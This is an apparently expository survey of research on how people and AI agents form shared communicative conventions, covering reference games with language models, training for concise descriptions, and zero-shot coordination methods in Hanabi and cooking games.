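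Fixed warnings reduced the number of crushed cups much more than adapting ones did, and people moved the cups faster with them. Parker had expected the missed warnings to make people distrust the machine, but in interviews they usually said it was improving. This good impression might not last in everyday use, since the sessions were short and the participants had never used an artificial hand before.

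People were also poor judges of what the signal was doing. Many who received fixed warnings thought a machine was adapting them, because the warnings felt inconsistent. One participant reported never hearing a warning without also crushing the cup, but the recordings showed 13 warnings and only six crushes. Designers therefore can't rely on users' impressions to judge whether an adapting signal works.

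Adaptive signals are less risky if the machine also gives a fixed one. The arm in the 2023 experiment signalled when it touched the wall as well as when it predicted contact, so its user got some information from the first movement. The hand could similarly have started with the fixed grip warning and added the predictive one as it became reliable.

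## Do people and language models develop a shared shorthand?

A language model can use words its partner already knows, so the partner doesn't have to learn what a signal such as a buzz means. But people who work together soon stop using full descriptions. In repeated reference games, pairs settle on a few words they both understand. If a model can't do this, its partner has to keep reading and writing long messages, and may still misunderstand them.

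### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. The model was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described a tangram, an ambiguous figure made of simple shapes, and the other tried to pick it out of a set of ten without asking questions. Both then saw the correct answer and swapped roles. Each figure came up once in every block of ten rounds. The researchers did not tell the 109 participants whether their partner was human.

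| Pair | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy at the end | Words per description in first block | Words at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 learned fastest, reaching 86 per cent by the second block, but they hardly shortened their descriptions. The mixed pairs improved too, but at the end they still chose the wrong figure about three times in ten. Their wording was less stable than that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues measured how many words two successive descriptions of a figure shared, as a proportion of all the different words in both. This proportion rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 for human pairs but only to 0.30 for mixed ones.

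The results suggest three possible explanations for the mixed pairs' difficulty:

- Words cost GPT-5 nothing. Typing takes a person time and effort, so she has a reason to drop any word she doesn't need.
- People and GPT-5 see the figures differently. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions were analogies such as "the ice skater". In model pairs, only 5 per cent were, and the rest mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with analogies.
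- GPT-5 doesn't learn from its partner's mistakes. Descriptions usually stayed closer to the previous wording if that wording had worked. When GPT-5 was describing figures to a person, success made no significant difference.

People may have added to the problem, since they wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for each other. Hawkins's model predicts that people will do this when a partner gives little sign of understanding.

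### Telling the model to write like a person

In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues gave some copies of GPT-5 extra instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, GPT-5 might first describe a figure as a "leaping dancer" and add details of the head, arms and legs, but write only "leaping dancer" by the last block.

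The instructions had the intended effect on style. Descriptions in mixed pairs became about as short as those in human pairs, and 53 per cent were analogies. GPT-5 also became more likely to keep wording that had worked. But accuracy rose only slightly and remained far below that of human pairs, and the overlap in wording did not rise significantly. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well, producing short, stable and accurate descriptions.

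Long messages therefore can't be the whole reason mixed pairs fail. It is also less likely that they fail because GPT-5 ignores whether its last description worked, since the new instructions largely fixed that without closing the gap. Another plausible explanation is that people and GPT-5 see the figures differently. An analogy only helps if the partner can see the likeness too, and GPT-5 may see a leaping dancer where a person sees someone kneeling.

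The instructions told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game went on, whether or not its partner understood them. Human speakers in earlier experiments kept their descriptions long when the listener made repeated mistakes. GPT-5 may therefore have dropped details that its partner still needed, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it shortened its descriptions at the right time.

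People also mistook this version for a human more often (59 per cent of those paired with it, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary GPT-5). Someone who makes this mistake may assume more common ground with their partner than there is.

### Baskets instead of figures

Another experiment found that even two copies of the same model could fail. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs matched photographs of baskets. One partner, the director, described 12 baskets in order, and the other, the matcher, had to find each one and put it in the correct place. The model was GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning turned off.

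| | Tangram experiment | Basket experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roles | Swapped every round | Stayed the same |
| Communication | One description, then a choice | Free conversation by text |
| Times each object came up | 5 | 4 |
| What the model received from earlier rounds | Text and pictures | Text only |

Human pairs improved from 80 per cent to over 90 per cent, while model pairs fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The model pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. Human matchers typically replied "got it", but the model often repeated the whole description.

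Mixed pairs had different problems depending on who was directing. When the model directed, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept adding new words to its descriptions. Some people tried to ask for clarification, then gave up. When a person directed, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve, even though these pairs exchanged the most messages.

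Several of the same researchers then investigated why the two experiments disagreed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) repeated the basket task with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. This time the models could look back at the pictures from earlier rounds, and accuracy stayed high. Not having those pictures may therefore explain much of the earlier decline, though the researchers had also corrected their software.

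Half of the pairs received a general instruction to be concise but informative. They remained wordy, averaging 1,251 words per round for GPT-5.2 and 710 for GPT-5.5. The others received an explicit instruction to shorten their descriptions each round, and used 63 and 76 per cent fewer words respectively. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 went from about five words per basket to fewer than three and still placed 97.5 per cent of the baskets correctly. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the instruction to shorten descriptions may not account for the whole difference.

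These models can produce short, stable labels, but they didn't infer on their own that their partner no longer needed the long ones. GPT-5.5 played only with copies of itself, so its success doesn't show that it could succeed with a person.

### When words cost something

Models may also shorten their messages without being told to if long ones cause them to fail. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a task in which one model could see an imaginary alien patient's symptoms and another had the list of treatments. Every character they sent used up a second of the time they had to save the patient.

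The models kept to ordinary English when they had 2,000 seconds per round. With 150 seconds, they often developed compact codes, but only if they could discuss their methods between rounds, when messages did not count against the time limit. They could recombine parts of these codes to describe new cases. A model that joined later could learn a code by watching others use it, even if it was a weaker model that had failed to invent one.

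These results support the idea that models are wordy because nothing penalizes them for using more words. But people couldn't understand the codes, so penalizing wordiness doesn't by itself produce a shorthand that people can share. One of the partners has to be a person, or at least a model that understands roughly what a person would.

### Rewarding success and brevity together

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, built this cost into training. They had a version of Google's Gemma 3 describe pictures to another model, which had to pick the right one out of four and could see the earlier rounds. In each round, the speaker produced four possible descriptions and the listener guessed from each. The researchers took the shortest description that had worked, *t\**, and paired it with every other description *t* that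 was longer or had failed:

{(*t\**, *t*) : words(*t*) > words(*t\**) or the listener guessed wrongly from *t*}.

Training then made the first description in each pair more likely relative to the second, up to a set margin.

Suppose the target is a photograph of a man in a wetsuit flying a red kite, and another of the four photographs also shows a red kite on a beach. The speaker produces these descriptions:

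| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man in a black wetsuit with a red kite | 9 | Right |
| man in black wetsuit | 4 | Right |
| red kite on the beach | 5 | Wrong |
| the kite | 2 | Wrong |

The rule ranks "man in black wetsuit" above the other descriptions. If it rewarded only success, the two descriptions that worked would rank equally, and the speaker would have no reason to drop the extra five words. "The kite" would rank highest if only brevity counted, even though it misled the listener.

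Descriptions can get shorter over a game even though the rule never compares a description with the one from the previous round. A listener who has seen the earlier rounds can understand a phrase that would have been unclear at the start, so the speaker learns to give details to a new partner and leave them out in later rounds.

The researchers tested the trained model with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the fourth repetition, people responded 52 per cent faster to its descriptions of photographs and 35 per cent faster to those of tangrams. A model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer over a game. When a model was rewarded only for brevity, a simulated listener's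 guesses were little better than chance.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can develop a shorthand with people. But the model always spoke and the person only chose a picture, so it never had to understand a person's shorthand. The tangram result also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding brevity, because before this training Vaduguru and colleagues had adapted the model's vision using people's written descriptions of tangrams, which probably made it see them more as people do.

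### Learning from television scripts

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on conversations written by people. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned a second time with a shorter phrase.

Suppose a character first mentions "the old blue truck with the dented door" and later just "the truck". In the training data, "the truck" is preferred to the full phrase for the later mention. The full phrase is preferred for the first mention, so the model doesn't learn to use a short name before anyone knows what it refers to. The researchers also trained the model to put a special marker before anything it was mentioning again.

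The main stage of training minimises

*L* = −*σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)].

*x* is the conversation, *y*₁ is the preferred continuation and *y*₂ is the other one. *π* is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, and *π*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the change in probability counts. At first the two models are identical, so *L* is −½ + ½ = 0. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of "the truck" while halving that of the full phrase, *L* falls to −⅔ + ⅓ = −⅓.

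Hua and colleagues tested the training method on a game in which the speaker describes everyday objects without naming them. Over six repetitions, messages from Gemma 2 shrank by 26 per cent, from 42 characters to 31, and those from Llama 3.1 shrank by 14 per cent, from 48 to 42. Without this training, the models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. People's messages shrank to 17 characters. The training barely affected the models' scores on a test of general ability.

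The method needs no simulated games, and what the models learned carried over to a task they hadn't trained on. But the scripts mainly teach a model what shortening looks like, not how to check whether a partner has understood. The tests also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as the listener, so they are weaker evidence about people than the experiments with Gemma 3.

A program could also keep an explicit list of the names that partners have agreed on, are still negotiating or have ruled out. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, tested this approach only on recorded games between people.

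### Do the partners see the same thing?

If two copies of a model succeed because they interpret things in the same way, two different models should work together less well. Zeng, Li and colleagues tested this in their basket task. When GPT-5.2 worked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever model was directing. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell from 25 per cent in the first round to 8 per cent in the last. When Claude described them to GPT-5.2, it rose from 33 to 63 per cent. The researchers ran each combination only once or twice, but the results suggest that two copies of the same model have a considerable advantage.

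Two copies of a model can also appear to have reached an agreement because they share a vocabulary. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a tangram game. They also created artificial pairs by combining descriptions of the same figure from two pairs that had never met. About 98 per cent of GPT-5's messages contained vocabulary that both partners used, in both real and artificial pairs. Among people, the share was about one in five in real pairs and far lower in artificial ones.

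GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable. Still, the comparison shows that shared wording between copies of a model is poor evidence of a convention. The accuracy of Jones's model pairs rose from 56 to 99 per cent, so they must have learned something from each other, or at least from the feedback. They may have started with much the same vocabulary and then learned which details distinguished the figures.

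In a larger group, the two ways of seeing can compete. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL described a single tangram over 40 rounds. In each round, every participant saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The table shows how similar the descriptions were in the last round; higher numbers mean closer agreement.

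| Share of models in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When one participant in eight was a model, the group agreed slightly better than people did alone, and about 80 per cent of the final expressions were analogies. When three in four were models, the group agreed almost as well, but only 5 per cent of the final expressions were analogies, and people had largely adopted the models' geometric language. Agreement was worst in groups with a share of models between these two, where neither side fully adapted to the other. The experiment did not test how useful the wording was, because nobody had to identify a figure from the descriptions.

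In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught people and Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, made-up words for coloured shapes. Pairs then played a game in which one partner named an item and the other had to pick it out of four, and both could change the words during play. People saw the shapes, but the model received the shape, colour and number as text, so it could not misread a picture.

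Mixed pairs of a person and a language model succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Human pairs reached 80 per cent in their last round. Model pairs developed longer words that more often had several meanings, and the words of mixed pairs were more like those of human pairs. In this game, the model seems to have adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model.

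Mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs when the model had no picture to interpret, so different ways of seeing the figures can't be the only obstacle. A difference in memory may be another. Llama had to work out the word for the item in play, but it could see the current words for the other items. People had to rely on memory, and after their initial training they could correctly recall only about a tenth of the words. A person may therefore change a word because she has forgotten it, and the model then has to work out that she still means the same thing.

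## Should a machine avoid private conventions or be taught people's own?

Two copies of a language model can communicate well with each other but badly with a person. The problem is worse for agents that learn cooperative games by playing with copies of themselves. Researchers have tried to solve it either by stopping the agents from inventing codes that a stranger couldn't read or by teaching them the codes that people already use.

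### A hint that means more than it says

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build a pile for each colour in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point for each card added, up to a maximum of 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit.

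Suppose the green pile has reached 1 and nobody has discarded a green card. Ana holds a green 4, and she tells Ben that exactly one of his cards is green. He can't see eight of the green cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, a 4 and the 5. Only a 2 would fit, so if he takes the hint literally, his card has a 25 per cent chance of being playable. But if he and Ana name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this", and he can safely play it at once.

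*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the card's colour grounded information, because the rules guarantee that it is true whoever gives the hint. Ben can learn that the card is playable only if he and Ana share a convention. Players can also build one convention on another. For example, if Ben doesn't play a card that Ana has marked as playable, he may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

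### Codes that strangers can't read

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Its self-play score measures how well it does with those copies, and its cross-play score measures how well it does with partners it didn't train with, often agents from separate runs of the same training method. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without practising together first, so a high self-play score alone is no evidence of it.

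In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Each code worked in the run that produced it and was, by Lewis's definition, a convention within that run's tiny population.

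The problem also occurs outside card games. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide up in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs.

### Choosing the odd lever

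Suppose Ana and a stranger each have to pull one of ten levers without talking, and they win a point if they pull the same one. This is like the corridor problem with ten options instead of two, and they win 0.1 points on average if they choose at random. Now suppose that matching on one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the other nine levers and win 1 point every time. But agents from separate training runs pull the same lever only one time in nine, so they win 0.11 points on average. If both pulled the 0.9-point lever, they would win 0.9 points every time.

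Other-Play is a training method that finds the odd lever. It trains an agent with a copy of itself, but randomly relabels any of the copy's choices that the rules treat as interchangeable. The agent looks for the strategy *π* that maximises

the average over *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

where *J* is the expected score, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. If the agent pulls a 1-point lever, its relabelled partner may pull any of the nine, so the average is 1/9. Relabelling can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever is like it, so the agent learns to pull that one.

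In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player, so the agents can't give green a special meaning that blue doesn't have. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which of their cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores stayed at about 24.

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with people. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, but they still lost all three lives in 45 per cent of the games with the Other-Play agent.

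Other-Play removes only codes that depend on the symmetries the designer has listed. Some agents still developed a private code in which a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card". People also notice things that the method ignores, so two strangers might, for instance, both pull the leftmost lever. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue in *ConventionPlay* that it is unrealistic to expect people to choose the solution that the symmetries favour, because their own experience shapes the conventions they use.

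### Building up from the literal meaning

Off-belief learning controls how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. At level 1, the agent treats every earlier move as if the partner had chosen it at random, but expects both of them to play well from now on. The value of what the agent has seen so far, *h*, is

*V*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *h*, *π*₀) *V*(*s*; *π*₁).

Here *s* is a possible state of the game, such as a particular set of hidden cards. *P* is how likely that state would be if all earlier moves had come from the random strategy *π*₀, and *V*(*s*; *π*₁) is the expected score if both players use the new strategy *π*₁ from then on.

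A small game shows why both assumptions matter. Ana can see whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Ben can also give up, which earns half a point. Ana can switch a lamp on or leave it off, remove the barrier so that Ben can see the animal, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point.

| Training method | What Ana does | Score with her own partner | Score with a stranger |
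| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | Uses the lamp as a code | 10 | 10 or −10, about equally often |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Removes the barrier | 5 | 5 |
| Best response to a random partner | Ends the game | 1 | 1 |

A level-1 Ben learns nothing from the lamp, because he treats Ana's choice as random. But once the barrier is gone, he can see the animal, whatever her reasons were. Ana expects him to use what he sees, so giving up 5 points to win 10 is worthwhile. If she expected him to guess at random, she would be better off ending the game.

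At level 2, the agent interprets earlier moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Suppose a level-1 Ana would give Ben the hint about his green card 60 per cent of the time if the card were playable and 20 per cent if it weren't. (These percentages are invented.) If she gives the hint, Ben should raise his estimate of the chance that he can play the card from 25 to 50 per cent. Now that he is more likely to act on the hint, Ana has more reason to save it for playable cards. If a level-2 Ana would give it 90 per cent of the time for a playable card and 10 per cent for an unplayable one, a level-3 Ben should be 75 per cent sure. The hint gradually comes to mean "play this", through steps that any agent trained in the same way would repeat.

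The table shows average Hanabi scores. The last column gives the scores with a program that imitates people's recorded games.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
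| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents score nearly 21 points without relying on any convention, so they lose only about three points by taking every hint literally. They score higher than Other-Play agents when paired with the agent that imitates people, even though Other-Play agents score higher with each other. A high cross-play score therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will play well with people.

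Off-belief learning needs players to take turns. In the corridor, Ana and Ben choose at the same time and have no earlier moves to interpret, so the method works like self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt to a partner and introduce conventions during a game, which their agents don't do.

### Agreeing by looking at the same thing

Sometimes no option stands out and no signal has a useful literal meaning. Suppose two agents have to pick the same card out of five that differ only in colour and position. Other-Play stops them from always picking green but gives them no other way to choose, so they match only one time in five. Two people might each look at a card, notice where the other was looking and settle on one.

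Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a similar process into a training method called MATE. Each agent has an attention map, which shows how much weight its neural network gives to each part of the scene. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the step before. MATE combines this with Other-Play and adds a training penalty, separate from the game's reward, that teaches each agent to attend to the objects its partner is about to attend to. For each step, the penalty is

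−Σ *q*(*e*) log *p*(*e*),

where *p*(*e*) is the share of the agent's attention on object *e*. The target *q*(*e*) is largest for the object that the partner is attending to now, and smaller for objects that the partner will turn to later. Only relevant objects count, so the agents gain nothing by attending to the same patch of background.

In the card game, agents had seven steps to point at cards before each made a private choice. MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time with copies of themselves and 82 per cent of the time with strangers. With strangers, every other method stayed at chance, as did MATE without the relabelling, the partner's map or the focus on objects. In a second game, where two agents had to collect apples together, MATE agents scored 0.45 with strangers and ordinary self-play agents scored 0.23.

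These agents receive a map of their partner's attention, which a person can't send. A robot would have to estimate a person's attention from her eyes, and she would have to notice and follow the robot's gaze, which people do only selectively. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners, so it is unclear whether the method would help people.

### Measuring what conventions add

A drop in score with a new partner shows that agents were relying on a convention, but not which one. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured conventions more directly. Each time someone plays a card in Hanabi, a computer can calculate the exact probability that it will fail, given the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is

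average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

In the worked example, five cards have predicted failure rates of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 per cent, which average 40 per cent. If only one of the five fails, the actual rate is 20 per cent, which is 20 percentage points below the prediction, so the players must have known, or at least guessed, more than the literal content of the hints.

Fukushima and Puphal compared agents trained by off-belief learning with 155 people who had played 425 games on a public website. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

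| Plays | Level-1 agents | Level-5 agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Right after a colour hint about that card | 1.0 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Right after a number hint about that card | 3.7 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | not reported | 13.7 | 61.3 |
| Right after a number hint about a different card | not reported | 10.3 | 41.1 |

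Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and people only 18.52, even though people had the larger gap. Much of the agents' gap comes from the rule under which Ben should play his green card. When level-5 agents played a card right after a colour hint about it, the literal risk of failure was 41 per cent, but they failed less than 1 per cent of the time. People and agents benefited about equally from this rule.

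The clearest difference is in hints that point to another card. Players call one such move a finesse. Suppose three people are playing, the red pile has reached 1, and Ana tells Carla that one of her cards is red. Ben can see that the card is a red 3, which can't be played yet. By their convention, Carla should play it, so the hint makes sense only if someone is about to play a red 2. Ben can't see a red 2 in either of the other hands, so he concludes that he has it. He plays the card in an agreed position, such as his newest, although nobody has told him anything about it. Carla can then play her 3.

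In the two-player games that Fukushima and Puphal studied, the hint is about one of the receiver's cards but means that he should play another. When people played a card that they had received no hint about after a colour hint, the literal risk was 70 per cent, but they failed 6 per cent of the time. The receiver partly infers the meaning by asking why his partner would give an otherwise pointless hint, much as players did when they saw a token on a scorpion. But the agreed position of the card to play is a taught convention. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays and gained much less from them than people did. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express these hints, since an agent trained this way interprets each hint as if a fixed, simpler player had given it.

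The players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the figures don't cover casual players. A second collection of 1,858 games from the same community showed the same pattern, with an overall gap of 27.6 points.

### The cost of losing a convention

Fukushima and Puphal then stopped level-5 agents from using some of their conventions. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But they often played the card a turn later, so they still got much of the hint's benefit. When the researchers banned such plays altogether, the agents lost 5.77 points.

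More narrowly defined conventions were easier to replace. Blocking the most important one lowered the agents' score by 0.39 points, but blocking equally many plays at random lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss came from the disruption itself. Blocking the top eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the losses from blocking each one separately. The agents could apparently work around one missing convention by using another. They had no chance to retrain, so these figures probably overstate the long-term loss.

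A convention can also do harm if only one partner uses it. Level-1 agents averaged 21.09 points with each other but only 19.33 with level-5 partners. The level-5 agents kept treating their partners' literal hints as signals to play a card. When they played a card right after such a hint, they failed 13 per cent of the time. An agent with a richer set of conventions therefore needs some way to tell whether its partner shares them.

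### Preparing for several conventions

An agent can also train with partners who follow different conventions. In the four-goal game, Kang and colleagues penalised practice partners for entering certain states, which pushed them into different ways of dividing up the goals. Agents trained with these partners averaged 957 points with strangers, compared with 77 for ordinary self-play agents.

Sriraman and colleagues point out that this kind of training usually produces followers that adopt their partner's convention even if it is a poor one. A new chef in a kitchen where the cooks divide the work badly could fit in, or could suggest a better arrangement if the others have the skills for it. ConventionPlay trains an agent with some partners that know one convention and others that can switch between several, so the agent has to find out what its partner can do and then steer them both to the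 best convention available. It did better than existing methods when paired with simulated partners that could adapt. With a person, though, each test of what they can follow takes time and may confuse them.

### Teaching an agent people's conventions

The simplest way to teach an agent a convention is to program it in. Bard and colleagues note that many early Hanabi agents followed the rule that a hinted card is playable. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, instead let agents learn from examples, supplementing ordinary self-play with records of how an existing group behaves.

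Suppose an agent is learning to drive through self-play, and keeping left works as well as keeping right. A few examples of people keeping right can tilt the agent towards the right early on, and self-play then strengthens the habit. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, explain that with such examples, self-play will reach people's convention from a wider range of starting points.

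To test whether an agent has learned people's conventions, researchers need people or a good substitute. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) introduced AH2AC2, a benchmark whose bots learned from more than 147,000 Hanabi games between people. Entrants get a much smaller set of games to train their agents on, then test the agents with the bots, which makes testing cheap and repeatable. Dizdarević and colleagues saw a pressing need for methods that could learn from so little human data.

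A machine can also get conventions from a language model, because people have written many of them down. The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, publishes rules for what each hint means. Suppose the red, green and blue piles have reached 3, the yellow pile has reached 4 and the purple pile has reached 2. Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is a 4. Under the H-Group's rules for a hint to play a card, Ben can conclude that the card is red, green or blue, because those are the only 4s that can be played next.

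### Language models that write the player

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games. Each model had two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and improve it. The researchers told the model that its program would play with independently written partners, but it never saw those partners. Separate runs shared no results and used differently worded instructions. The finished programs then played without further help from the models.

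One test was Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which two cooks make soup to a recipe that only one of them can see. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six standard kitchens pose three kinds of problem:

- In the demonstration kitchens, the uninformed cook can work out the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.
- In the grounded kitchens, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other for 5 points. Like removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game, this works without any prior agreement.
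- In the test-time kitchens, the cooks have only arbitrary signals, so they have to establish what these mean as they play.

The table shows average cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method. The third column gives the best result among the earlier methods that Chirra and colleagues compared.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
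| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

MATE, which learned from images, scored 132 in the simple demonstration kitchen, better than the earlier methods in the table but well below the language models' programs.

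The test-time results are the most important for joint action, because the programs had to form a convention with a stranger during the game. Suppose Ana stands on the left to mean onion soup, while Ben takes that to mean tomato. One wrong delivery shows them that their codes are opposite. If only one of them switches, they will understand each other from then on, but if both switch, their codes will still be opposite. Many of the models' programs checked for signs that a convention had broken down and then changed their behaviour to establish a new one.

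In another test, Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to bring matching colours together. In the version with nine cards and imperfect memory, earlier methods scored almost nothing. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 in cross-play and those written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people, a figure based on only 25 games. With 16 cards and perfect memory, programs written by both models averaged 8.0, while the earlier method that Chirra and colleagues used for comparison scored zero.

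### Conventions supplied as text

For Hanabi, the researchers gave some of the models the H-Group's beginner rules, with worked examples. They tested the models with the AH2AC2 bots and with a community-made bot that follows the same rules.

| Player | With strangers made the same way | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
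| GPT-6 Astra, no rules supplied | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules supplied | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no rules supplied | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules supplied | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| Hybrid guided by Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The written rules greatly improved play with the bot that follows them. With the bots trained on human games, the rules made little difference and may even have made Claude Fable 5.1's programs do slightly worse. A community's written rules are therefore an imperfect guide to how its members play.

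Even without the rules, the models' programs did much better with the rule-following bot than off-belief learning did. The models may have drawn on what they already knew of the rules. In a quiz by Chirra and colleagues, four models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the available points for recalling the H-Group's rules but got only 42 to 75 per cent of the worked examples right.

Applying a rule takes a different skill from knowing it, and weaker models did worse when they had more rules to apply. When paired with each other, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.2 points without the written rules and 0.9 with them.

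The hybrid players combine both approaches. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play, but also rewarded it for choosing the move that a language model's program would have made. The network minimises

*L* = *L*(self-play) + 0.2 × *L*(imitation),

where the second term grows as the network becomes less likely to choose the program's move. Self-play makes the network a strong player, and the program steers it towards conventions that others know. The hybrids did about as well with each other as the best earlier agents, and better than any of the other players with both kinds of bot. They even scored more with the rule-following bot than its own copies did, at 22.0 and 21.7 against 21.1.

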